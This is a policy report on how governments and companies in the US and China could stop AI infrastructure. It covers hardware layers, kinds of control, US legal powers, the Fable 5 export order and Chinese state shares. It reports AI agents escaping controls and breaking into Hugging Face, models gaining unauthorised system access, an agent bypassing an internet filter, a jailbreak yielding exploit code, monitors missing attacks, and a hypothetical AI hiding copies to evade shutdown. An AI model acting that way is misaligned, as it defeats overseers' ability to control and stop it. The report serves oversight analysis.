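# State control over shutting down AI infrastructure in China and the Gulf

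## What has to be switched off, and what it means to control it

AI infrastructure is the equipment companies use to train and run AI systems. It consists of specialised chips, the data centres that house them, the cloud software that assigns them to customers, and the power and network lines that serve the buildings. "Compute" is the processing capacity it provides, and "hyperscalers" are the companies that run cloud data centres on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba.

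Shutdown power is the ability to stop this equipment and keep it stopped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives two cases in which a government might need it: a data centre is running an AI that has escaped human control, or a malicious group is using an AI for a large cyberattack. In the United States, private companies own most of the equipment, so the government has to use law, contracts or persuasion to get them to act. In China, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, the state owns, directs or finances many of the firms concerned. Even there, the state's ability to have the machines turned off depends on which part of the equipment it tries to stop and what kind of control it has over that part.

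### The layers of AI infrastructure

A powerful AI system has no single plug because it runs across many machines at once, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out. The narrowest place to intervene is the AI service itself, where the developer can suspend a customer, halt an agent (an AI program that carries out tasks on its own) or withdraw a whole model. OpenAI rebuilt its procedure for this after AI agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An automated monitor now reads the agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes.

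So a stop at this layer can take effect within the hour. Stopping one agent does little other damage, but withdrawing a whole model also takes down the products that other companies have built on it. Detection is the weak point. In a test that Axios describes, Anthropic, another American developer, ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks got through every time, and the monitoring reliably caught only eight. The method also works only if the developer is willing to act and nobody else has a copy of the model on their own machines.

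The layer below the service is the cloud's control plane, the software the operator uses to start, stop and assign machines. *Control planes and data planes*, a technical guide from Amazon's cloud arm, Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives launching a new virtual machine as a typical control-plane action. The operator can use the same software to cut off a customer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) rates this as highly feasible and notes that operators do it widely. However, it judges that an operator cannot single out one model without looking directly at the customer's code or data. An operator that knows only that some customer is running a dangerous model may therefore have to cut off many innocent customers.

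Officials can use the control plane to stop machines, but an emergency order that disabled the control plane itself would leave the AI running and remove the best tool for stopping it selectively. AWS's *Static stability* describes how AWS builds its services to keep operating normally when something they depend on fails. As a result, an operator can shut the control plane off without affecting any machine already running, according to Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS*. During an AWS outage in October 2025, existing machines stayed available, according to BTW Media's *The Region Customers Can Leave but Not Always Escape*.

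The method for shutting down a whole data centre is crude and does not depend on software. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes unplugging the site from both its primary and backup power supplies. Someone at the switchgear can stop the machines almost immediately, but this also stops all other computing on the site, so the paper recommends keeping AI chips apart from important non-AI systems. Staff can also unplug particular servers, and cameras or inspectors can confirm that they did, but this takes longer and requires knowing which servers to unplug.

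A utility that cuts the grid supply to a data centre may not shut it down, because data centres have generators and energy stores. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of their power systems, recommends that operators plan for "fault ride-through", the capacity to stay connected while the grid supply is disturbed. On 1 March 2026, during Iranian attacks on the UAE, objects struck an AWS data centre there and started a fire. The fire department cut the power by shutting off both the mains and the generators, which required no login and no knowledge of what the machines were doing. More than five hours after the strike, AWS was still waiting for permission to restore power, according to the company's update in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*.

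The drone strikes on AWS data centers in the Gulf show how hard it is to shut down a cloud by destroying buildings. Drones hit two sites in the UAE directly and damaged another in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Cloud companies keep capacity at several sites in case they lose one, but *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this protection failed because several sites were damaged at once. Even so, some workloads in the UAE region were still running normally two months later, according to heise online's *After drone attack*. AWS urged customers to move what they could to other regions and restore the rest from remote backups, Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* reported. The same steps that help a bank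 recover could also keep an AI running after a government tried to stop it.

Cutting power to a district or a whole region shuts down more machines, but the harm rises steeply. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists the infrastructure an AI depends on in rough order of the harm that shutting it down would do, from data centres (the least) to power (the most). He reserves widespread power cuts as the most extreme option because they would disrupt medical care, food and water, possibly for billions of people.

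Cutting the network isolates an AI without stopping it. An agent that attacks outside computers loses its targets, and users lose the service, but the chips keep running. A training run, which needs its chips close together, could in principle continue inside a disconnected building. The cut also disconnects everything else that uses the same lines. Gruetzemacher accepts that a complete global network shutdown would be particularly difficult, though he thinks partial cuts would still disrupt a runaway system.

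The supply and upkeep of chips is the slowest layer. A government that blocks new chips, spare parts or repairs limits what a data centre can do in later months and years, but leaves today's machines running. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would change this by using chips that run only with a valid "operating license", so that whoever issues the licences could stop the chips remotely. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist but need hardening against people who try to get round it. Barnett and colleagues rate the technology as less ready. They put hardware mechanisms of this kind in their lowest class of readiness, for things that lack even working prototypes, and restrictions applied at the data centre in their highest.

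All these measures depend on the AI still being in data centres. Barnett and colleagues doubt that anyone could shut it down once it had spread to personal computers.

### Four meanings of control

When somebody claims that a government or a company "controls" a data centre, the claim can mean any of these:

- It has the authority to order a stop, whether from a law, a contract or ownership.
- It has operational control, meaning the staff, credentials and equipment that can actually stop a machine.
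- It can make an order obeyed, for instance by fining the company, dismissing its managers or sending police.
- It can prevent a restart.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) defines operational control as the ability to observe a system, make decisions about it, validate those decisions and act on them. Being able to switch the system off is therefore only part of control. An owner who has access to the building but cannot see the workloads can shut machines down without knowing what they are running.

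Preventing a restart is easy to overlook, and Gruetzemacher treats it as a separate stage. He argues that if the authorities lift a shutdown before removing whatever caused it, they return to roughly the same danger. The same model would start again from the same files. He also imagines a hostile AI that has hidden copies of itself on consumer devices and waits for news that the restrictions are ending. That scenario is speculative, but customers do keep backups at other cloud companies, and these could be used to restart a model.

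An invented case shows how the four can be split among different parties. A cloud company from country B remotely runs a data centre in country A. One of its tenants is an AI developer whose agents have begun attacking banks. A's interior minister has the legal right to order the tenant off, but only the cloud company's engineers, who work in B, have the credentials to do it. They hesitate because the tenant threatens to sue. B's government is best placed to persuade them, since the company's directors and most of its money are there. The engineers finally delete the tenant's machines, but the developer keeps a copy of its model with another firm in country C, and only C's authorities can stop it from starting again there. A's minister could instead have sent someone to cut the power, which would have stopped the attack from this building but also shut down the payroll systems of all the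 other tenants.

### Cloud operators as intermediaries

Everybody in that story needs the engineers, and a similar observation led Heim and colleagues to propose cloud operators as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Advanced AI needs so much compute that developers must either rent it from a small number of operators or run large data centres themselves, and the proposal covers both. Operators could probably tell from their existing billing and usage records that a customer is training a very large model, and they can withdraw the machines. Heim and colleagues would have them protect AI systems from theft, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce rules against violators, much as banks check their clients and freeze suspicious payments. However, some operators develop AI themselves or have close ties with a developer, so they may be policing their own business.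 Customers could also move to countries with laxer rules, and the proposal's American example rests on a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked. Operators may not want the job either. Tan (2026) observes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that they generally say they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly for privacy, although they have the technical means.

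### Territory and nationality

If a state has to go through the operator to shut down a data centre, it matters which governments can give the operator orders. International law recognises several grounds for jurisdiction, and two of them are relevant to data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct on its soil or with substantial effects there, so the host country can claim jurisdiction over every data centre within its borders. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Both Saudi Arabia and the United States can therefore claim jurisdiction over an American company that runs a data centre in Riyadh.

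Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to estimate how far the nationality principle reaches. In 2024 they used a standard question to ask Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute" projects, such as data centres, supercomputers or national clouds. When it returned nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases, and they reviewed every entry by hand. Their sample contained 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth about $360 billion in total. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided the cloud service there, but not if it only supplied money or hardware. Since few projects publish chip counts, they used investment as a stand-in for compute.

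| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China (sites inside and outside China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country itself (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

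American companies run a minority of the projects but account for nearly half of the investment. Chinese companies working outside China account for about 1% of the investment. Saudi Arabia is one of only five countries in the sample with both American and Chinese operators. Richardson and colleagues then combined their 48% figure with an industry estimate that 54% of the world's compute is in the United States. Adding 48% of the remaining 46% gives the American government a possible legal claim on about 76% of the total.

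That number deserves caution, as they insist. More than a third of the investment has no known operator. Some of the projects are only planned and may never be built. Governments underreport sensitive sites, and the gap is worst for China, so the study provides little information about who runs what there and probably overstates the American share of the world total. The search question may also have favoured projects that governments advertise as national ventures over ordinary commercial ones. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the announcement of Stargate UAE, the large campus that the Abu Dhabi group G42 is building.

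The study also does not measure shutdown power. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim does not amount to control, because several governments can have claims on one site, and whether any of them prevails depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and the agreements between the states. As evidence that legal claims can reach across borders, they cite US and Chinese laws that oblige companies to hand over data stored abroad. A company can hand over a copy without shutting down the data centre or disrupting its other customers, so it may well comply with such an order but resist one to turn the machines off.

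A host state has the opposite problem, because it has a strong claim to control the infrastructure but few people of its own who can operate it. Companies now sell governments "sovereign" clouds and AI data centres. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these deals with the oil concessions of the twentieth-century Middle East, which gave foreign companies exclusive rights to land inside another state's territory. The paper grants that the parallel is imperfect, since the oil companies came to extract a resource and the AI companies present themselves as supplying one. When a data centre is on a government's territory but someone else employs the engineers, the government can cut the power more easily than it can stop a single customer from using the site.

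## How the US government gets a cloud company to stop something

The US government does not own the big cloud companies or employ their engineers, so officials who want an AI stopped have to find a legal basis and deliver an order to the right company. The company can comply, negotiate or sue, and a judge may review the order. If the order stands, the company's staff carry it out. In June 2026 the government went through most of this process with Anthropic, and the company's two most powerful models were offline for more than two weeks.

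### The Fable 5 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon invests heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, so the warning about the jailbreak came from the kind of cloud operator that Heim and colleagues wanted as an intermediary, with the close business ties that worried them.

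David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says that officials first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused (cited in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic considered it minor and later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including several older and weaker ones.

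At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. This was an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export and takes effect without the public consultation that a new rule requires. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to block chip exports to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

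The order's legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the provisions Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, whereas the order covered foreigners of every nationality. A more basic problem is whether answering a user's question counts as an export at all. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 never receives the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to run a copy. Commerce stated in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

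Commerce could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by "distillation", which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak, because the rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exempt compiled software even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The House also seems to have doubted that existing law was enough, since it passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Other lawyers think the government had a stronger case. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later.

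Anthropic complied within hours, although it disagreed with the order. The letter gave no specifics about the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had good reason not to risk relying on the legal argument, because a wilful breach of the export-control statute can mean up to 20 years in prison. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could not cut off only foreign users, and its staff turned both models off for everyone. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that people sign up with little more than an email address and can easily disguise their location.

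The worldwide shutdown was therefore a by-product of an order about foreigners. If Anthropic had been verifying its customers' nationality, it could have complied and kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to attack a power grid. The order also left the company's other models alone and did not require it to turn off chips. That was a reasonable response to a jailbreak, where the danger comes from users. The order would have done much less about an AI misbehaving inside Anthropic's own network, with American staff running it.

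No court ever decided whether the order was lawful, so Commerce can still try the same kind of letter on another company. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on 23 June and asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to show that the government went beyond its powers altogether. Legion claimed this, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). But the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

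The government also controlled the restart. It approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which Commerce's own AI researchers had tested. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to future models and significant compute for testing. Some of this extended work they were already doing together, but an order of doubtful legality had put the government in a strong position to ask for more.

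### Stopping an AI inside the United States

Export law is little help if no foreigners are involved. Suppose an American company's AI is out of control in a Virginia data centre, only American staff can access it, and the company thinks it can fix the problem without shutting anything down. No federal statute clearly lets the government order the company to shut those machines down, so officials would have to rely on a broad reading of a law that Congress wrote for another purpose.

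The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American sanctions. Once the president has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad, he can block dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, so the president could plausibly use IEEPA to make an American cloud company cut off a foreign customer.

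IEEPA is poorly suited to an American developer's own model. The government might argue that foreigners have an interest in the developer, since the UAE has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM, but that argument would extend a statute about foreign threats to nearly every large company in the country. IEEPA also bars controls on "informational materials", and a developer could claim that a model and its answers qualify. The president has already declared an emergency over foreign exploitation of American information technology, but that declaration is a poor basis for using IEEPA here, according to Harvard Law Review, because it targeted imports.

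The Defense Production Act of 1950 does not require a foreign connection. It lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence, and make companies put government orders ahead of other work. Officials might use the allocation power to shut something down indirectly, by reserving a whole data centre for the government so that the operator had to remove whatever was running there. However, Congress wrote the Act to get things produced, and a judge might not accept an allocation whose only purpose was to leave chips idle. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it.

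Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 authorizes shutdowns much more directly. If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, he may close any "facility or station for wire communication" or have its equipment removed. Congress wrote the law with telephones and telegraphs in mind. The government could make a reasonable case that the wording covers the network lines into a data centre, but it would struggle to argue that it covers a chip training a model. Cutting the lines would isolate the AI but leave it running. The president might cite the war with Iran to meet the wartime condition, but an accident at an AI company would not meet it by itself.

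For ordinary crime, the government can use a simpler method and get a judge's warrant to seize servers. This works well against a person who rents machines to rob banks. It is less clear what happens when an AI breaks into a bank without being told to, because most crimes require intent.

A president with no suitable statute could also claim an inherent power to act in an emergency. President Truman did so in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him, but the ruling took almost two months, and the government held the mills for most of that time. Even an unlawful order might end an AI emergency if a company obeyed it for a few weeks, so the government's power here depends on the company obeying first and suing afterwards.

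### A kill switch in law

Congress had not settled any of this by the end of November 2026. President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI and security on 2 June, but an executive order cannot by itself give him powers over private companies that Congress has withheld. The closest proposal to a shutdown law is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

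According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident and would face fines of up to $2 million a day for violations, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

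These rules would leave out some of the cases that matter most. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But the bill exempts incidents during structured testing, and that attack began inside an internal test. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and the attack involved an unreleased model. The revenue rule could exclude new models too. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Commerce stopped it, so it had no revenue from the previous year, and the bill might not have covered it unless officials counted it as a continuation of earlier Claude models. A 15-day reporting period is too long for an emergency that develops in hours, unless the government hears about it from someone else.

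In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress met in January, when he would join the leadership of a Democratic House. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The FRONTIER Act, another bill with sponsors from both parties, covers audits and incident reports. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that its Democratic author was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner.

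### When the companies stop themselves

Most of the year's other stops were the companies' own decisions. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access in September, OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. It then halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving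 our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

There is no public sign that the government ordered any of these pauses. Officials may still have influenced them, since a Senate inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack was under way by September. The pauses went further than Commerce's action in June because the companies stopped training as well as access. The companies also decided how much to stop and when to start again. OpenAI, for example, said in September that it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

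### When a company refuses

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best recent test of what happens when a company refuses a government demand, although the Pentagon wanted it to lift restrictions, not to stop something. According to Anthropic's court filing, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 and demanded access for "all lawful uses" that September. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

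The dispute became public in February 2026, and on 4 March the Pentagon notified Anthropic that it was designating the company a supply chain risk under two procurement laws. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and the Pentagon also began removing Claude from its own systems. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result.

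Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August a federal judge in California struck one down and found that the Pentagon had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The vote was 2–1. The majority held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to stop it performing military tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

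In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the same court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

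A company can refuse the government and stay in business. The Pentagon could stop buying Claude and make its contractors do the same, but the ruling did not bar the rest of the federal government from using it, and private customers kept their access. The courts were also too slow to matter in an emergency. The first of the two rulings came about five months after the designations, long after the contracts were gone.

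The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage developers from building the emergency switch that the Kill Switch Act would require. The government can more easily stop a model in an emergency if its developer can restrict or withdraw it remotely. But the Pentagon treated Anthropic's control over what Claude will do as a danger to military operations, and two judges agreed. The case concerned restrictions built into the model rather than an emergency switch, but a military customer could object to a switch for much the same reason. A developer that wants defence contracts may therefore prefer not to have one.

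### Is the government still at arm's length?

The government has recently bought shares in some private companies, which makes its relationship with them less arm's-length than it was, but none of these holdings gives it a way to stop an AI. When Intel announced in August 2025 that the government would take roughly a tenth of its shares, it described the holding as passive, with no board seat or other governance rights. The government will also take an additional 4% of GlobalFoundries, a UAE-backed chipmaker, according to *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal* (Fitzgerald, 2026). A shareholder of that size can vote and complain but cannot give the staff orders. Both companies make chips, so even full ownership would not give Washington the credentials to a cloud provider's machines.

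The "golden share" in US Steel, a condition of the company's sale to Nippon Steel, carries much stronger rights, letting the president appoint a director and veto certain decisions, such as moving production abroad or closing plants. Such a veto is mostly useful for keeping things running. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois mill after the administration threatened to use its veto. A similar share in a cloud company could let the government forbid the closure of a data centre, but the government would need a different right to order a closure. Chinese special management shares also combine a small holding with unusual powers.

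The White House Accord of September 2026 covers the relevant companies, but it is voluntary and the government cannot enforce it in court. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump and agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor or a board committee might persuade a company to stop something dangerous sooner, but the accord gives officials no power to order a stop.

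The president can sometimes get a company to act just by asking. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, on 12 November 2026 after a personal scandal, and the board said five days later that it did not intend to bring him back. Lau and colleagues report that the board had reinstated him by 23 November, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors to do it. The directors had no legal duty to agree, but Nvidia depends on the administration for permission to sell its best chips abroad. A cloud company with large federal contracts might find it just as hard to refuse a president who wanted a model switched off or left on.

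## Ownership, special shares and party committees in China

China's central government owns the companies that supply data centres with electricity and network connections, but private companies run most of the country's AI cloud. Officials can ask a state company to cut power to a whole building, but if they want to stop one AI and leave everything around it running, they will probably have to ask a private company such as Alibaba or ByteDance.

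### Who owns which switch

| Company | Owner | What its staff can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| State Grid, China Southern Power Grid | The state | Mains electricity |
| China Telecom, China Mobile, China Unicom | The state, with private minority shareholders | Network lines, their own clouds, and the supply to tenants in their data centres |
| Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu | Founders and private investors | Their own clouds and AI services |
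| ByteDance | Founders, staff and private investors | Its cloud, Volcano Engine, and its AI services |
| Huawei | A trade union committee, on behalf of employees | Huawei Cloud, but not necessarily the systems it has sold to others |

State Grid supplies most of the country, and China Southern Power Grid supplies five southern provinces. Both have experience cutting off selected customers, having rationed electricity to factories during the 2021 shortages. Officials would still need someone on site to turn off the generators, and some sites do not get all their power from the public grid. A computing cluster in Inner Mongolia receives wind and solar power through a dedicated line that bypasses the grid, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. A unit of Huadian, another state company, appears to run the project,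 so the government could cut off that supply too, but officials would need to know to contact Huadian.

The three telecom operators run most of China's long-distance network lines. They also rent out data-centre space, and can cut the power or the connection to a tenant's racks without the tenant's passwords. All three have large computing businesses. China Telecom's *Announcement of Interim Results for the Six Months Ended 30 June 2026* (2026) reports cloud revenue of RMB 61.8 billion, or about $9 billion, for the first half of 2026. Over the same period, China Mobile earned RMB 52.9 billion from computing services, according to CLS's *A-Share Leading Companies Set to Pay Over RMB 50 Billion in Dividends* (2026), and China Unicom (2026) reported RMB 41.9 billion, which includes rent from data centres.

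It is hard to say what share of the cloud market this amounts to. Omdia's *Mainland China Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rises 26% in Q4 2025* gives Alibaba 37% of the market in the last quarter of 2025, Huawei 17% and Tencent about 10%. But in its *Announcement of Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, China Telecom cites the research firm IDC to claim second place in basic public cloud services, and China Mobile says that it has entered the top three. These rankings must be based on different measures. China Telecom reported RMB 120.7 billion in cloud revenue for 2025. Average quarterly revenue at that rate would be about 30% of Omdia's whole market, far more than Huawei's share, so China Telecom is evidently counting a lot that Omdia leaves out.

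Four private companies together held about 74% of China's AI cloud market in 2025, based on Omdia's estimates. UDN's *阿里雲火爆 市占第一名…去年衝上38%* reports those estimates as 38.1% for Alibaba, 20.4% for ByteDance's Volcano Engine, 9.4% for Baidu and 6.3% for Tencent, with China Telecom at 5.9%. In the narrower market for access to language models, IDC puts Alibaba's share at 46.6% in the first half of 2026, according to Eastmoney's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%* (2026). These are shares of sales to customers, so they provide little information about the machines on which Alibaba or ByteDance trains its own models. Those machines may matter more in an emergency, and employees of private companies run them too.

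Huawei leads the market for hybrid cloud, which combines rented computing with a customer's own equipment, and China Telecom is second, according to UDN's *陸混合雲市場規模續擴大 華為領跑硬體、阿里雲軟體稱霸*. But if a bank buys a Huawei system and runs it on its own premises, the bank's staff can switch it off and Huawei may have no access to it. A large share of the hybrid cloud market therefore gives Huawei less shutdown power than the same share of the public cloud market would.

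Huawei's ownership has long been disputed. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds under 1% of the shares, and a trade union committee holds the rest. Huawei says its employees own it, but Christopher Balding and Donald Clarke argued in *Who Owns Huawei?* (2019) that the employees have only a contractual right to share in the profits. They also argued that if the committee works like other Chinese trade unions, which answer to the Party, the state may in effect own the company. Huawei rejected this. Who owns Huawei would make little difference in an emergency, because its managers have operational control either way and the union committee does not direct the engineers.

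Contacting a single cloud company may not be enough to stop an AI developer. *China's rising clouds* (Cline, 2025) reports Forrester's finding that 92% of Chinese organisations use several public clouds, and adds that the AI developer DeepSeek trained its models on clusters from several providers. To stop a developer like that, officials would need to reach every provider or the developer itself.

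### State shareholding and executives' careers

The government holds its shares in the telecom operators and grid companies mainly through a central agency, the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission. A majority shareholder can replace the board, but the required notices and meetings take far too long for an emergency.

The Party's control over appointments gives officials a much faster way to get a state company to act. The Central Organization Department, the Party's personnel office, selects the heads of the most important state companies and can move them around like civil servants. In August 2015 the chairmen of two supposed competitors, China Telecom and China Unicom, swapped jobs, and a vice-minister from the industry ministry took over China Mobile. A chairman who gets a call from a senior official has reason to comply even without a threat of dismissal, because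 he knows the caller's colleagues will decide his next post.

State appointment could also make an executive hesitate. If he shuts down a cloud that hospitals and ministries use and the alarm is false, he could lose his career over that too. He might reasonably want a clear instruction from someone senior enough to take the blame, which a junior official who notices the problem overnight cannot give. State appointment makes an outright refusal unlikely, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will act before the order comes.

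The central government also had trouble controlling what local officials did with data centres, even though the state owned much of the equipment. Local governments built many data centres on the assumption that state bodies would rent them, and many ended up running at only 20–30% of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*. The central planning agency reviewed the sector and banned small computing projects funded by local authorities.

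### Special management shares

A special management share is a small state holding, usually 1%, that carries extra rights. According to Sayari (2026), a company that sells corporate-ownership data, such shares were originally meant to let media companies grow with private and foreign money while the government kept some influence over them. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state bodies that took such shares to ask for at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times (2023).

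The best-documented holdings are in ByteDance and Alibaba:

- A fund linked to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the body that regulates online services and public-facing AI, bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology. It can name one of the unit's three directors. It chose Wu Shugang, a party official, who has a say in strategy, acquisitions, the distribution of profits and content, according to Asia Fund Managers.
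- On 4 January 2023 an entity under the CAC's fund bought 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba unit, to tighten control over content on the video site Youku and the browser UCWeb. The unit appointed a director called Zhou Mo, which is also the name of a mid-level CAC official.
- In September 2022 the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group took 1% of Alibaba's Youku Film and Television unit and appointed a director, according to Sawt Beirut.

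In January 2023 the government was also discussing taking a stake in one of Tencent's main Chinese units. Mezha reported that Tencent wanted the buyer to be a state body from Shenzhen, its home city, rather than the Beijing fund that had invested in Alibaba.

The Irish Times reported that the government's rights were unclear in many of the deals. Angela Zhang, a law scholar, told Global Finance (*Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*) that the government's holdings in ByteDance and the social media company Sina let it appoint a director, veto important decisions and have a more direct say over content.

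Even interpreted broadly, these rights would be of little use for stopping an AI. One director out of three cannot give engineers orders, and a veto, like the American government's over US Steel, cannot start a shutdown. The British government's golden share in Royal Mail has the same limit, since it covers decisions such as moving the headquarters (Caixin, 2026). The Alibaba holdings are also outside its cloud business, and a director of a video business has no obvious authority over Alibaba Cloud.

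ByteDance is somewhat different, because a government-appointed director with a say in strategy could press the company to limit a risky AI product long before an emergency. He could also tell officials what the company is planning, or warn executives that the government is serious. But officials can also contact ByteDance directly, without a board seat.

### Party committees

The Party's constitution requires most workplaces with at least three full party members to set up a party organisation, and Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for it to operate. These rules cover private companies too, so nearly all the large cloud operators have a party organisation, but its formal role depends on who owns the company.

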